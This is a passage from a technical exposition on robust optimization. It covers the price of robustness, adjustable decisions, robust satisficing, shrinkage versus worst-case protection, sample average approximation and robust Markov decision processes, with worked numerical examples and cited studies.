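At Γ = 20, the nominal price is 0.032 dollars per dollar invested, and the lowest result in Bertsimas and Sim's simulations rises from 0.911 to 1.125. This is still below the guarantee of 1.147 because some simulated errors fall outside the budget set. If every error is at its upper or lower limit with equal probability, the result falls below the guarantee about 4% of the time.

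Once Γ reaches about 41, the best portfolio switches from all 150 stocks to stock 1 alone. If the errors are independent and at their limits, this nearly doubles the standard deviation of returns, from 0.013 to 0.024. Diversification doesn't help against a worst case in which most stocks do badly together, so the optimizer picks the stock with the smallest possible loss. An investor who believes the errors are independent therefore gives up mean return and gets a riskier portfolio. But if the whole market could fall at once, stock 1 would be the better choice.

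The fourth problem is the truss from the 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues. Under the intended load, the robust design's compliance, which measures how much the truss gives way, is only 0.2% higher than the nominal design's. Over the whole set of loads, the robust design's worst compliance is 1.003, or 0.3% above the nominal design's compliance under the intended load. The nominal design's worst compliance is above 3,360, which amounts to total failure.

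### Why the price varies

In a linear program, the nominal price depends on how much slack the plan must leave and how much each unit of it is worth. One more kilogram of resin would let the paint workshop make one more drum of gloss and one fewer of matt, for a gain of 10 dollars. At the estimated resin need, the robust plan leaves 1.82 kilograms unused, which costs 18.2 dollars, the price found above. This calculation is exact as long as the same constraints determine the plan.

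Protection worsens the objective only slightly when there are many independent errors, because less slack is needed for a given failure rate. The loss is also small when many solutions are nearly tied, because the planner can move to a safer plan with almost the same value. The truss is an extreme case, since many designs are nearly as stiff as the best one under the intended load. The NETLIB repairs worsened the objective by at most 1% for errors of 0.1%, which also suggests near-ties.

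Protection against parameter error can be worthwhile even when it makes the solution much worse at the nominal parameter values. In the antenna study, when there are no errors, protection more than triples the sidelobe level. But errors of 0.1% make the nominal design useless, and the protected design then performs far better.

### Decisions that can wait

Recourse also lowers the price, because the planner does not have to fix every decision for the worst case in advance. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs*, introduced the adjustable robust counterpart for this purpose. The lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives a small example of how much this can matter. The planner minimizes x₁ subject to

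x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂ for every ζ between 0 and ρ

If the planner must fix x₂ before seeing ζ, x₂ must satisfy the first constraint for ζ = ρ, and x₁ must satisfy the second for ζ = 0, although ζ cannot have both values. The lowest cost is then 2/(1 − ρ), which is 20 for ρ = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.99. If the planner can choose x₂ after seeing ζ, the cost never exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

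The gain arises because both constraints depend on the same uncertain number. The lecture proves that adjusting does not lower the guaranteed cost if each constraint has its own uncertain data, varying separately from the rest, and the possible plans are bounded. All the constraints can then face their worst-case data at once. Adjusting may still improve the results when the data are better than the worst case.

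Recourse can also let errors cancel when they otherwise could not. In a construction schedule, each constraint typically contains the uncertain duration of only one job, so accepting a 1% or even a 10% risk for each job saves little compared with full protection. If the planner can decide how much to speed up a job after seeing how long the earlier ones took, many constraints contain several independent durations, and early finishes in some jobs can offset delays in others.

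The same lecture tests affine rules, such as "order 50 units plus 0.8 times last month's demand", on 768 randomly generated inventory problems with one product, ten periods and demand uncertainty of 10% to 50%. In every problem, these rules achieved the same guaranteed cost as the best possible rules. The next table compares this cost with that of a static plan, which fixes all orders in advance.

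| Guaranteed cost of the static plan | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Equal to the adjustable plan's | 38% |
| Up to 2 times as high | 23% |
| 2 to 10 times as high | 14% |
| 10 to 1,000 times as high | 11% |
| No feasible static plan | 15% |

Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo later proved that affine rules are optimal for problems of this kind when each period's demand varies within its own range. The result is fragile and fails, for example, with several products. It also applies only to the guaranteed cost, and if the planner minimizes average cost instead, the best rules are often much cheaper than affine ones. In another small example from the lecture, affine rules guarantee a cost of 2, the same as a static plan, while a rule based on an absolute value guarantees 1.79.

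### The same guarantee at a lower price

Some robust plans give up more profit than their guarantee requires. Suppose gloss earns between 20 and 40 dollars a drum, matt earns 20, and the resin need is exactly 2 kilograms. In the worst case both paints earn 20 dollars, so any plan for 80 drums that the resin allows guarantees 1,600 dollars. A solver might return 80 drums of matt, which never earns more. A plan with 20 drums of gloss and 60 of matt has the same guarantee but earns 1,800 dollars if gloss earns the estimated 30 dollars a drum, and 2,000 at best.

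Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, show that standard robust optimization can produce such inferior plans. They call a robust plan Pareto optimal if no other plan is at least as good for all parameters in the set and better for some. For a linear objective with uncertain coefficients, the planner can find one by solving a second problem that selects, from the plans with the best guarantee, the one with the highest value at a point inside the uncertainty set, such as the estimates. This plan is Pareto optimal because the difference in value between two plans is linear in the parameters, so any plan that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher value at that point. The worst-case price stays the same, and the nominal price can only fall. In the example it falls from 200 dollars to zero.

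A budget set can also be too large for the plan it protects. In *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, Poss (2013) considers problems in which the planner selects a few items from many, such as the roads on a route. If a network has 2,000 roads with uncertain travel times, the simple probability bound requires a budget of √(2 ln(1/0.05) × 2,000), or 109, for a 5% failure rate. This budget protects a 25-road route against delays on every road at once. Poss makes the budget depend on the number of items selected, k, using √(2 ln(1/ε) × k). For 25 roads and a failure rate ε of 5%, the budget is 12.2, with the same probability guarantee.

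In earlier knapsack tests, variable budgets reduced the price of robustness by an average of 18%. In Poss's route and network problems, they cut the optimal cost by anywhere from less than 1% to 40%. These are reductions in the computed worst-case cost, and part of the saving comes from a more accurate forecast, because a smaller budget lowers the computed cost even if the plan stays the same. The method adds little computing time when the budget is a linear function of the plan, and a planner can approximate the square root with such a function.

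### Starting from a target

Instead of choosing the size of an uncertainty set, a planner can say how much value to give up and ask for the most protection at that price. Long, Sim and Zhou proposed this approach, called robust satisficing, in 2023. As Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, describe it, the planner sets an acceptable expected cost τ and solves

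minimize k subject to E_P F(x, ξ) − τ ≤ k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P

Here d(P, P̂) is the distance between a possible true distribution and the observed one. The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected cost can rise above the target τ as that distance grows. The planner might set τ at 5% above the lowest average cost in the sample. A higher target allows a less fragile plan.

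Suppose the investor from the earlier example, whose two assets have past returns averaging 7% and 6%, accepts an average of 6.69% on that data. The least fragile portfolio puts 69% in the first asset and 31% in the second, with a fragility of 0.756. If the true distribution is d percentage points away in Wasserstein distance, the expected return is at least 6.69 − 0.756d. Putting everything in the first asset guarantees 7 − d, which is lower once d exceeds about 1.3.

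Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with a radius of 2 percentage points gives exactly the same portfolio. The two methods often produce the same set of plans as their tuning parameters vary, and Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call satisficing a robust formulation "in disguise" under typical convexity assumptions. In such cases, satisficing gives up as much nominal performance as DRO for the same protection. However, planners may find a target return easier to choose than a distance between distributions. In experiments by Li and colleagues, satisficing was also less sensitive to its tuning parameter than DRO was.

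Another version fixes the value the plan must guarantee and maximizes the radius within which the plan guarantees it. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this version to choose actions that reach a threshold under the widest range of disturbances. For an investor who requires a guaranteed 5.18%, the same 69–31 split gives the largest radius, 2 percentage points. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the fragility idea to individual outcomes instead of expected costs, so that a decision misses its target only slightly when the prediction error is small.

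### How much protection to buy

Tests on market data confirm that a plan can have too much protection as well as too little. *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints* (2026) evaluates robust portfolios of S&P 500 shares on data not used to choose them. Portfolios met both their return and risk targets when the size of the uncertainty set was between 0.003 and 0.047. With smaller sets they exceeded the risk target, and with larger sets they missed the return target. These limits apply to one data set, and according to the paper there is no uniform rule for choosing the size.

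*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) suggests plotting each plan's average cost against its sensitivity to errors in the distribution. The curve shows how much each further reduction in sensitivity raises the average cost, so the planner can stop where the increase becomes too large. The shape of the uncertainty set also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a plan protected by a budget set is more sensitive to a reweighting of the observed outcomes than the unprotected plan. A planner can therefore accept a higher average cost for robustness and still become more vulnerable to a kind of error that the set leaves out.

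The size of the uncertainty set is hardest to choose when a prediction is usually accurate but has no useful error bound, as with many machine-learning models. Kurtz and van Parys give the example of a firm that places a hub to minimize the average squared distance to its customers. Moving even a small share of customers to the edge of a large region greatly raises this average. The lowest average the firm can guarantee therefore grows with the region, even if the uncertainty set is small.

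Minimizing the largest regret over the set is a common alternative, but the resulting plan can protect less against bad cases than the nominal plan. Kurtz and van Parys instead compare a plan's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost achievable by a planner who knew the size of the prediction error. Their method limits this gap for all error sizes at once, so the plan costs little extra when the prediction is good and gets worse only gradually as the error grows. In their experiments, it gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case results on new data.

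## Honest forecasts versus better decisions

Protection against parameter error can make a forecast more reliable, improve the decision, or both. A lower forecast reduces disappointment even if the planner makes the same choice, but reducing regret requires a different choice.

### The same deduction for every option

In the earlier example of three projects each worth 1,800 dollars, the selected project's estimate averages 1,885 dollars. If the planner subtracts 85 dollars from every estimate, the forecast for the selected project is right on average, but the planner still selects the same project. Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2021) note in *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* that shifting a forecast by a constant never affects the decision.

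Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) sometimes has the same effect. In the earlier example of guessing a random quantity from ten observations, the sample mean has an average loss (the squared error) of 90 on the sample but 110 on new data. Suppose the planner guards against all distributions within a type-2 Wasserstein distance δ of the sample, which limits the root-mean-square distance that probability moves. The worst expected loss of a guess is then (√(sample loss) + δ)². With δ = 1, this is about 110 for the sample mean, so the forecast is now about right. But the sample mean, which has the lowest sample loss, also has the lowest worst-case loss, so the planner still chooses it, as Philpott (2022) shows in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*.

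Protection can change the choice only if it lowers the estimated value of some options more than others. Suppose a firm estimates that a mine is worth 1,900 dollars, with a standard error of 200, and that a warehouse is worth 1,850, with a standard error of 50. Subtracting one standard error from each leaves 1,700 and 1,800 dollars, so the firm now prefers the warehouse. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on how much such projects are usually worth.

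### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, the main rival to worst-case protection, uses this information directly. Suppose the true values of similar projects are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the prior. If an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the average true value of projects with that estimate is the posterior mean:

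αV + (1 − α)m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The correction is called shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward m, with imprecise estimates pulled further. If m is 1,800 and τ is 100, α is 0.2 for the mine and 0.8 for the warehouse. The posterior means are 1,820 and 1,840 dollars, so the ranking reverses. If both estimates had a standard error of 100, α would be 0.5 for both, the posterior means would be 1,850 and 1,825, and the mine would stay ahead. With a common prior and equally precise estimates, shrinkage corrects the forecasts but never changes the ranking.

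Shrinkage differs from pessimism because it raises estimates that are below the prior mean. If the estimates were 1,700 for the mine and 1,740 for the warehouse, the posterior means would be 1,780 and 1,752. The mine would then rank higher, whereas subtracting one standard error from each estimate would put the warehouse ahead by 190 dollars.

The next table compares four rules over many pairs of projects with these standard errors, assuming the prior is correct. A firm that knew the true values would earn $1,856 on average.

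| Rule for choosing the project | Average forecast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1,900 | 1,832 |
| Highest estimate, minus 68 dollars for every project | 1,832 | 1,832 |
| Highest estimate minus one standard error | 1,792 | 1,827 |
| Highest posterior mean | 1,840 | 1,840 |

The uniform deduction gives an honest forecast but does not improve the choice. Subtracting a standard error makes the choice slightly worse here, because the firm rejects too many good mines. Shrinkage changes the choice in about a fifth of pairs and removes a third of the regret. If the prior is correct, no other rule based on these estimates selects projects with a higher average true value. The forecast is then also correct on average for the project the firm selects, because the posterior mean already accounts for all the information in the estimates.

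These advantages depend on the prior. If the firm believes that m is 1,900 when it is really 1,800, it expects 1,897 dollars on average but gets 1,833, almost the same as it would get by choosing the highest raw estimate. To depend less on a guess, the firm can use a hierarchical prior, which it partly estimates from the options themselves. For example, if the estimates for many projects have a standard deviation of 141, and each has a standard error of 100, the total variance is about 20,000. Errors account for 10,000 of it, so τ is about 100.

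According to *The optimizer’s curse*, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one by Gelman a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A recent version for online experiments, *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments, so an unusual experiment need not follow the common pattern. In simulations and in tests at Meta, the method reduced bias more than existing methods.

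### Why protection gains little in large samples

Sample average approximation (SAA) is the natural baseline for testing whether protection improves decisions. In the guessing example, the sample mean has an average regret of 10. If the planner shifts every guess by 2, the average regret rises to 10 + 2² = 14, because the shift does not offset the random error on average.

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves a general version of this result. With n observations, the SAA solution has a random error of order 1/√n. Protection adds a shift proportional to its strength λ, and the regret is roughly the square of the total error. There are three cases:

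- If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, protection makes no difference to the regret in large samples, apart from negligible terms.
- If λ shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the regret is much larger than under SAA.
- If λ shrinks at the same rate, protection raises the average regret and also makes it more variable.

A planner who especially dislikes large regrets therefore has no reason to prefer the protected solution. The theorem covers penalties on the decision, DRO with divergence sets and a common form of Wasserstein DRO. It also covers Bayesian methods, whose advantage disappears in large samples because the data outweigh the prior.

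The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The observations must be independent and come from the distribution that will determine the actual cost. The planner must know the feasible region, the number of decision variables must stay fixed as the sample grows, and the solution must respond smoothly to the data. The theorem does not cover linear programs because their solutions either stay at one corner of the feasible region or jump to another.

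Lam's result is compatible with the proof by Van Parys and colleagues that DRO is optimal for limiting disappointment. Sutter and colleagues extend that proof to some kinds of dependent data. Both proofs concern the lowest forecast that the true cost rarely exceeds. As Lam points out, a valid upper limit on a decision's cost does not imply that the decision is better than another.

### When protection beats the sample average

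*A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that in smooth problems with a moderate amount of data, some departure from SAA generally gives a higher average reward. However, the better direction can be optimism, which means choosing the decision with the best expected reward under a favourable distribution near the sample. The gain is of order 1/n², so ten times as much data makes it about a hundred times smaller. Lam's theorem leaves out terms that small, so the two results do not conflict.

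In an example from Gotoh and colleagues, a shop buys an item for 9 dollars and sells it for 10. Demand is usually a little above 250 but sometimes falls far below. Over 5,000 simulated data sets of 30 observations each, the SAA order earned 189 dollars on average, and no pessimistic order did better. The best optimistic order earned 193, but its profits varied much more. A planner with one data set would also have to work out whether to be optimistic or pessimistic. Gotoh and colleagues tried to estimate this by resampling the data. The estimate was correct 88% of the time with 30 observations, but only 49% with 15.

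Anderson and Philpott (2021), in *Improving Sample Average Approximation Using Distributional Robustness*, derive conditions under which DRO helps in quadratic problems without constraints. DRO reduces the average cost if the benefit of making the solution less variable across samples outweighs the added bias. Suppose a producer can make x units at a cost of ½x² and sell them at an uncertain price z. The best output equals the expected price, so SAA sets output to the average observed price. One kind of DRO moves some probability from the highest observed price to the lowest, which reduces output.

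If prices are symmetric around their mean, this protection always raises the average cost. If prices are occasionally very high, a little protection helps. A sample that contains such a price overstates the mean and also has a wide range, so protection reduces output most when output is most likely to be too high. For ten observations from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, moving 3% of the probability reduces average regret by about 8%, but moving more than 6% makes the result worse than SAA. The shop in the previous example occasionally has very low demand instead, which helps explain why optimism worked better there.

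Strong protection can also help if it happens to suit the distribution. In the guessing example, a large enough set of this kind leads to guessing the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. Philpott calculates that, for 100 observations from a uniform distribution, the midpoint has about a sixteenth of the sample mean's variance. Lam's theorem does not rule this out because the protection does not shrink as data accumulate. But for 100 observations from an exponential distribution, the midpoint averages 2.6 times the true mean.

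### Giving up average reward for lower variance

Gotoh and colleagues argue that the main benefit of DRO is a less variable reward. Near the SAA solution, a little protection reduces the variance in proportion to its strength, but reduces the average reward on the sample only in proportion to the square of its strength. If some protection reduces the variance by 10% and the average reward by 4 dollars, half as much reduces them by about 5% and 1 dollar. A small amount of protection can therefore be attractive even if it does not raise the average reward.

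Lam objects that planners who care about variance should include it in the objective from the start, and that much of the variation averages out if they use a decision many times. Gotoh and colleagues reply that a lower variance also makes the average less sensitive to errors in the distribution. When rewards vary widely, a small error in the probability of an extreme outcome has a large effect on the expected reward. Lam's argument is strong if future data resemble the sample, but repetition does not average out an error in the distribution.

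### Estimated portfolios against equal weights

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared optimized portfolios with one that ignores the data and splits money equally among N assets. They tested 14 models, including the standard mean-variance method and extensions designed to reduce estimation error, on seven sets of market data. They estimated each portfolio from past returns and measured its performance on later ones.

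The comparison used three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading the portfolio requires. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal weights on these measures.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with parameters typical of the US stock market, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It*, say this raises a serious issue about the practical value of investment theory. The method needs so much data because average returns are hard to estimate precisely. If monthly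 returns have a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of data give an average return with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points a month. Reducing this to 0.1 points would take 2,500 months of data.

Bowei Li examined whether the choice of data sets biases comparisons between optimized and equally weighted portfolios. The optimized portfolios did significantly better in at most 10% of the data sets, and most of the strategies did significantly worse in aggregate.

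These tests measure the quality of decisions, and they show that optimizing noisy estimates can be worse than ignoring them. They do not show that equal weights are optimal, or that worst-case protection is better than shrinkage. Equal weights are an extreme form of protection, since the investor's portfolio in the earlier Wasserstein DRO example approaches equal weights as the radius grows.

### Where protection does more than correct a forecast

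Lam lists several settings in which other methods can improve on SAA. For some inventory problems, other methods do better at every sample size and for every possible parameter value. Penalties can help when only a few of many decision variables matter. In some nonsmooth problems, the regret of SAA falls only like 1/√n, while that of DRO with a chi-squared set falls like 1/n. A planner who solves many similar problems can also combine their data and shrink each solution toward a common one.

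Protection can also help when the future differs from the past. Suppose one supplier always costs 100 dollars a month, while another costs nothing in 95% of months and 1,500 dollars in the other 5%. The second is cheaper on average, at 75 dollars. If the bad months become twice as common, its average cost rises to 150 dollars. More data from before the change would make the planner more confident in the wrong supplier, but an ambiguity set that includes the new frequency would lead the planner to choose the first.

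To prepare for such changes, planners can choose adverse scenarios and combine them with the sample average, as *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) does. In its portfolio test, adding data from past financial crises improved performance on new data. The benefit depends on choosing scenarios that resemble what happens later.

When the errors are in constraints, even a uniform correction can change the decision. If the paint workshop lowers all its profit estimates by 5%, it still makes 20 drums of gloss and 60 of matt. If it raises all its resin estimates by 5%, the best plan becomes about 15 drums of gloss and 65 of matt, with a profit of 1,752 dollars instead of 1,800. If the true needs are 5% higher, the original plan runs short of resin, and the workshop earns only 1,705 dollars after cutting its output of matt. Adding the 5% margin therefore costs 48 dollars if the original estimates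 are right and gains 48 if the higher ones are. If both cases are equally likely, the margin raises average profit when a shortage causes any further cost, such as a late delivery.

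## Robust Markov decision processes

Most of the problems so far have one or two stages, so a wrong estimate affects the result only once or twice. If a planner faces the same decision every week, a wrong probability affects every week that follows. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward for each step.

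A policy gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. The planner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its amount. The discount factor γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) measures roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks. The value V(s) is the best expected total from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

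V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Value iteration starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the work needed by most algorithms for discounted MDPs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

### How one wrong probability adds up

Suppose a machine earns 100 dollars in every week that it works, and the workshop scraps it when it breaks down. The two states are "working" and "broken", and a broken machine is worth nothing. If the machine breaks down with probability p each week, a working machine is worth

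V = 100 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The workshop estimates p at 1%, but the true figure is 2%. The chance of surviving the first week is then 98% instead of 99%, which hardly matters, but the chance of surviving 100 weeks is 13% instead of 37%.

| Discount factor γ | Value if p = 1% | Value if p = 2% | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 917 | 847 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 | 3,356 | 1,669 |
| 0.999 | 9,099 | 4,766 | 4,333 |

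The same error of one percentage point reduces the value by 8% when the planner looks about 10 weeks ahead and by 48% when the planner looks about 1,000 weeks ahead.

### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP replaces the estimated transition probabilities with an uncertainty set 𝒫 and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed value:

maximize over π: min over P in 𝒫 of the expected discounted reward of π under P

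Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973. The modern theory comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Researchers often describe the problem as a game against an opponent called nature, who sees the policy and picks the worst probabilities in the set.

The key assumption is rectangularity. In its simplest form, each pair of a state and an action has its own set 𝒫(s, a), and nature's choice for one pair does not restrict its choice for any other. The worst case for a whole sequence of decisions then splits into a separate worst case for each step, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

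V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

Value iteration still converges because each step multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If two guesses for V differ by at most d in every state, their worst-case expected values also differ by at most d. Discounting reduces this bound to γd, and choosing the best action cannot increase it.

Suppose the workshop can also run the machine gently. It then earns 70 dollars a week and breaks down with a probability that the workshop knows to be 0.5%. At full speed it earns 100 dollars, and the workshop knows only that the breakdown probability is at most 2%. With γ = 0.99 and a starting guess of zero, the first step gives 100 dollars for full speed and 70 for gentle running, so V = 100. The second step gives

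- full speed: 100 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 100 = 197.0
- gentle: 70 + 0.99 × 0.995 × 100 = 168.5

After n steps, V is the best guaranteed value for a machine with n weeks left. Full speed is the better choice for the first 31 steps. From step 32 on, a working machine is worth enough that the extra breakdown risk outweighs the extra 30 dollars. The values converge to 4,682 dollars, and the robust policy for an unlimited horizon is to run the machine gently.

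If the estimate of 1% is right, full speed is worth 5,025 dollars, so the price of robustness at the nominal parameters is 343 dollars, or 7%. If the true probability is 2%, the robust policy is worth 1,327 dollars more than full speed. Full speed is better only if the true probability is below about 1.15%.

Each step of the robust recursion contains a small optimization problem, which for relative-entropy sets is again a search over one number. In a shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests with a similar set, robust value iteration took almost twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

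### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Rectangularity allows nature to combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the workshop now repairs broken machines, and one technician does both the maintenance and the repairs. If the technician concentrates on maintenance, the machine breaks down in 1% of weeks, and a repair succeeds with probability 10% each week. If the technician concentrates on repairs, the figures are 2% and 20%.

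| Breakdown probability | Repair probability | Value of a working machine | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9,167 | yes |
| 2% | 20% | 9,131 | yes |
| 2% | 10% | 8,463 | no |

A rectangular set contains the third case because breakdowns and repairs belong to different states. A workshop that relied on the robust value would sell the machine for 8,800 dollars, even though the machine is worth at least 9,131 dollars no matter how the technician divides the time.

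The same thing can happen over time. Iyengar describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. Suppose there are between 15 and 45 blue balls, and a bet pays 90 dollars if the ball is red. The bet is worth 30 dollars, since a third of the balls are red. But the rectangular model allows the number of blue balls to differ between the two announcements, even though the urn stays the same. In the worst case, it uses 15 blue balls for the first announcement, so the ball is not green with a probability of 50%, and 45 for the second, so a ball that is not green is red with a probability of 40%. The computed value is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 = 18 dollars.

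Rectangularity, as Iyengar defines it, also lets nature choose new probabilities every time the process returns to a state. A machine with a fixed breakdown rate does not behave this way, but Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that over an infinite horizon, the best guaranteed value is the same whether nature must fix its choice once or can keep changing it. Under a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, nature faces the same problem at every visit and gains nothing by changing its choice. Over a finite horizon the two values can differ, but the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

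### Linking the transitions

Restricting the set to combinations that can really occur would remedy this, but it generally makes the problem intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that, for general sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) report in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the proof uses an MDP with only one action, so the difficulty lies in finding the worst transition probabilities rather than in choosing a policy. Many linear constraints link these probabilities, and finding the worst ones amounts to solving a problem with yes-or-no variables. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust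 Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the best policy may also have to take past states and actions into account.

Researchers have therefore looked for sets that link some transitions and still allow dynamic programming. An s-rectangular set links the actions within a state but doesn't link different states. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome with an unknown probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If the worst case is chosen separately for each action, both can fail. If both must use the same p, tossing a coin to choose between them succeeds half the time, whatever p is. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to be random, while a set that treats each action separately always has a best policy that isn't random. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) speeds up the calculations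 for many s-rectangular sets by reducing each step to a small number of simpler problems.

To link different states, Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that a few underlying factors drive all transitions. In medicine, for example, a patient's genetics may affect how the illness develops at every stage. Each row of transition probabilities is then a known mixture of r uncertain distributions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over the factors i = 1, …, r

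Nature can choose each factor wᵢ separately, but a change in one factor affects every state that uses it. This r-rectangular problem is tractable because the planner can treat the factors as extra states. The process moves from a state to a factor with known probability, and from there to the next state with uncertain probability. In this larger MDP, the uncertainty is rectangular in the ordinary sense.

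Factors do not cover every kind of link. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters often couple the transitions in other ways, and that a Bellman-type equation then typically fails. The 2025 paper on Lp sets studies a simpler link, a single limit on the total error across all states. According to *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), non-rectangular sets can be narrower and less cautious, but the guarantee on the algorithm's regret worsens by an amount that may depend on how far the set is from the nearest rectangular one.

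### The price in lost return

Iyengar measured how much a robust policy loses when the nominal parameters are correct, using random stopping problems in which the planner decides each period whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. The problems had 100 or 200 states and 10 or 20 periods. Iyengar estimated the transition probabilities from a simulated path of each process and built relative-entropy sets around the estimates. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the nominal policy if the estimates were right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the nominal policy. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states, and calls the results preliminary.

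Goyal and Grand-Clément found a much less favourable trade-off in a machine-maintenance problem. The machine has eight stages of wear and two repair states. It earns 20 a period while it works, 18 during a normal repair, 10 during a long repair and nothing once it has failed. In each period, the operator either waits or orders a repair, and the discount factor is 0.8. They computed a nominal policy and a robust policy for an s-rectangular set, and evaluated both at the estimated probabilities, at the worst probabilities in the set, and on average over 10,000 random samples of the probabilities near the estimates. In the table, 100 is the nominal policy's value when the estimates are right.

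| Largest error in a probability | Estimates right: nominal, robust | Worst case: nominal, robust | Random errors: nominal, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100, 99.3 | 91.7, 91.9 | 98.5, 97.7 |
| 0.07 | 100, 98.5 | 88.6, 89.1 | 98.0, 96.6 |
| 0.09 | 100, 97.8 | 85.5, 86.6 | 97.6, 95.8 |

With the largest errors, protection raises the worst-case result by 1.2 points but lowers the result by 2.2 points if the estimates are right and by 1.8 points under random errors. The operator should therefore accept it only if the worst case is a serious possibility.

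They also computed a robust policy for a set with 12 factors, and it was identical to the nominal policy. The linked set thus avoided a costly and mostly useless change, but the experiment does not show that protection with factors improves decisions. The two sets also limit the total error differently, so their sizes may explain part of the contrast.

### The price in data

Robustness can also increase the amount of data an algorithm needs. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how many samples an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best robust value. They assume the algorithm can sample the next state from a simulator for every state and action. It uses these samples to estimate the transition probabilities, puts a rectangular set of radius σ around the estimates and solves the robust Bellman equation.

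The answer depends on the distance that defines the set. They compare the chi-squared divergence, introduced earlier, with total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For S states, A actions and a small enough ε, the required numbers of samples are as follows, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

- ordinary MDP: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)
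- total variation: SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²)
- chi-squared: at most SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

With total variation, learning a robust policy takes the same amount of data as learning an ordinary one when σ is below about 1 − γ, and less by a factor of σ/(1 − γ) when σ is above that. With chi-squared and a σ of about 1, it takes more data by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The next table applies these results to γ = 0.99.

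| Set | Radius σ | Samples compared with an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | up to 0.01 | the same |
| Total variation | 0.1 | a tenth |
| Total variation | 0.5 | a fiftieth |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 100 times as many |

For other chi-squared radii σ, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning when σ is between about 1 − γ and (1 − γ)^(−1/3), here 0.01 and 4.6, or above about (1 − γ)^(−3), here a million. Outside these ranges, their upper and lower bounds do not determine whether it needs more.

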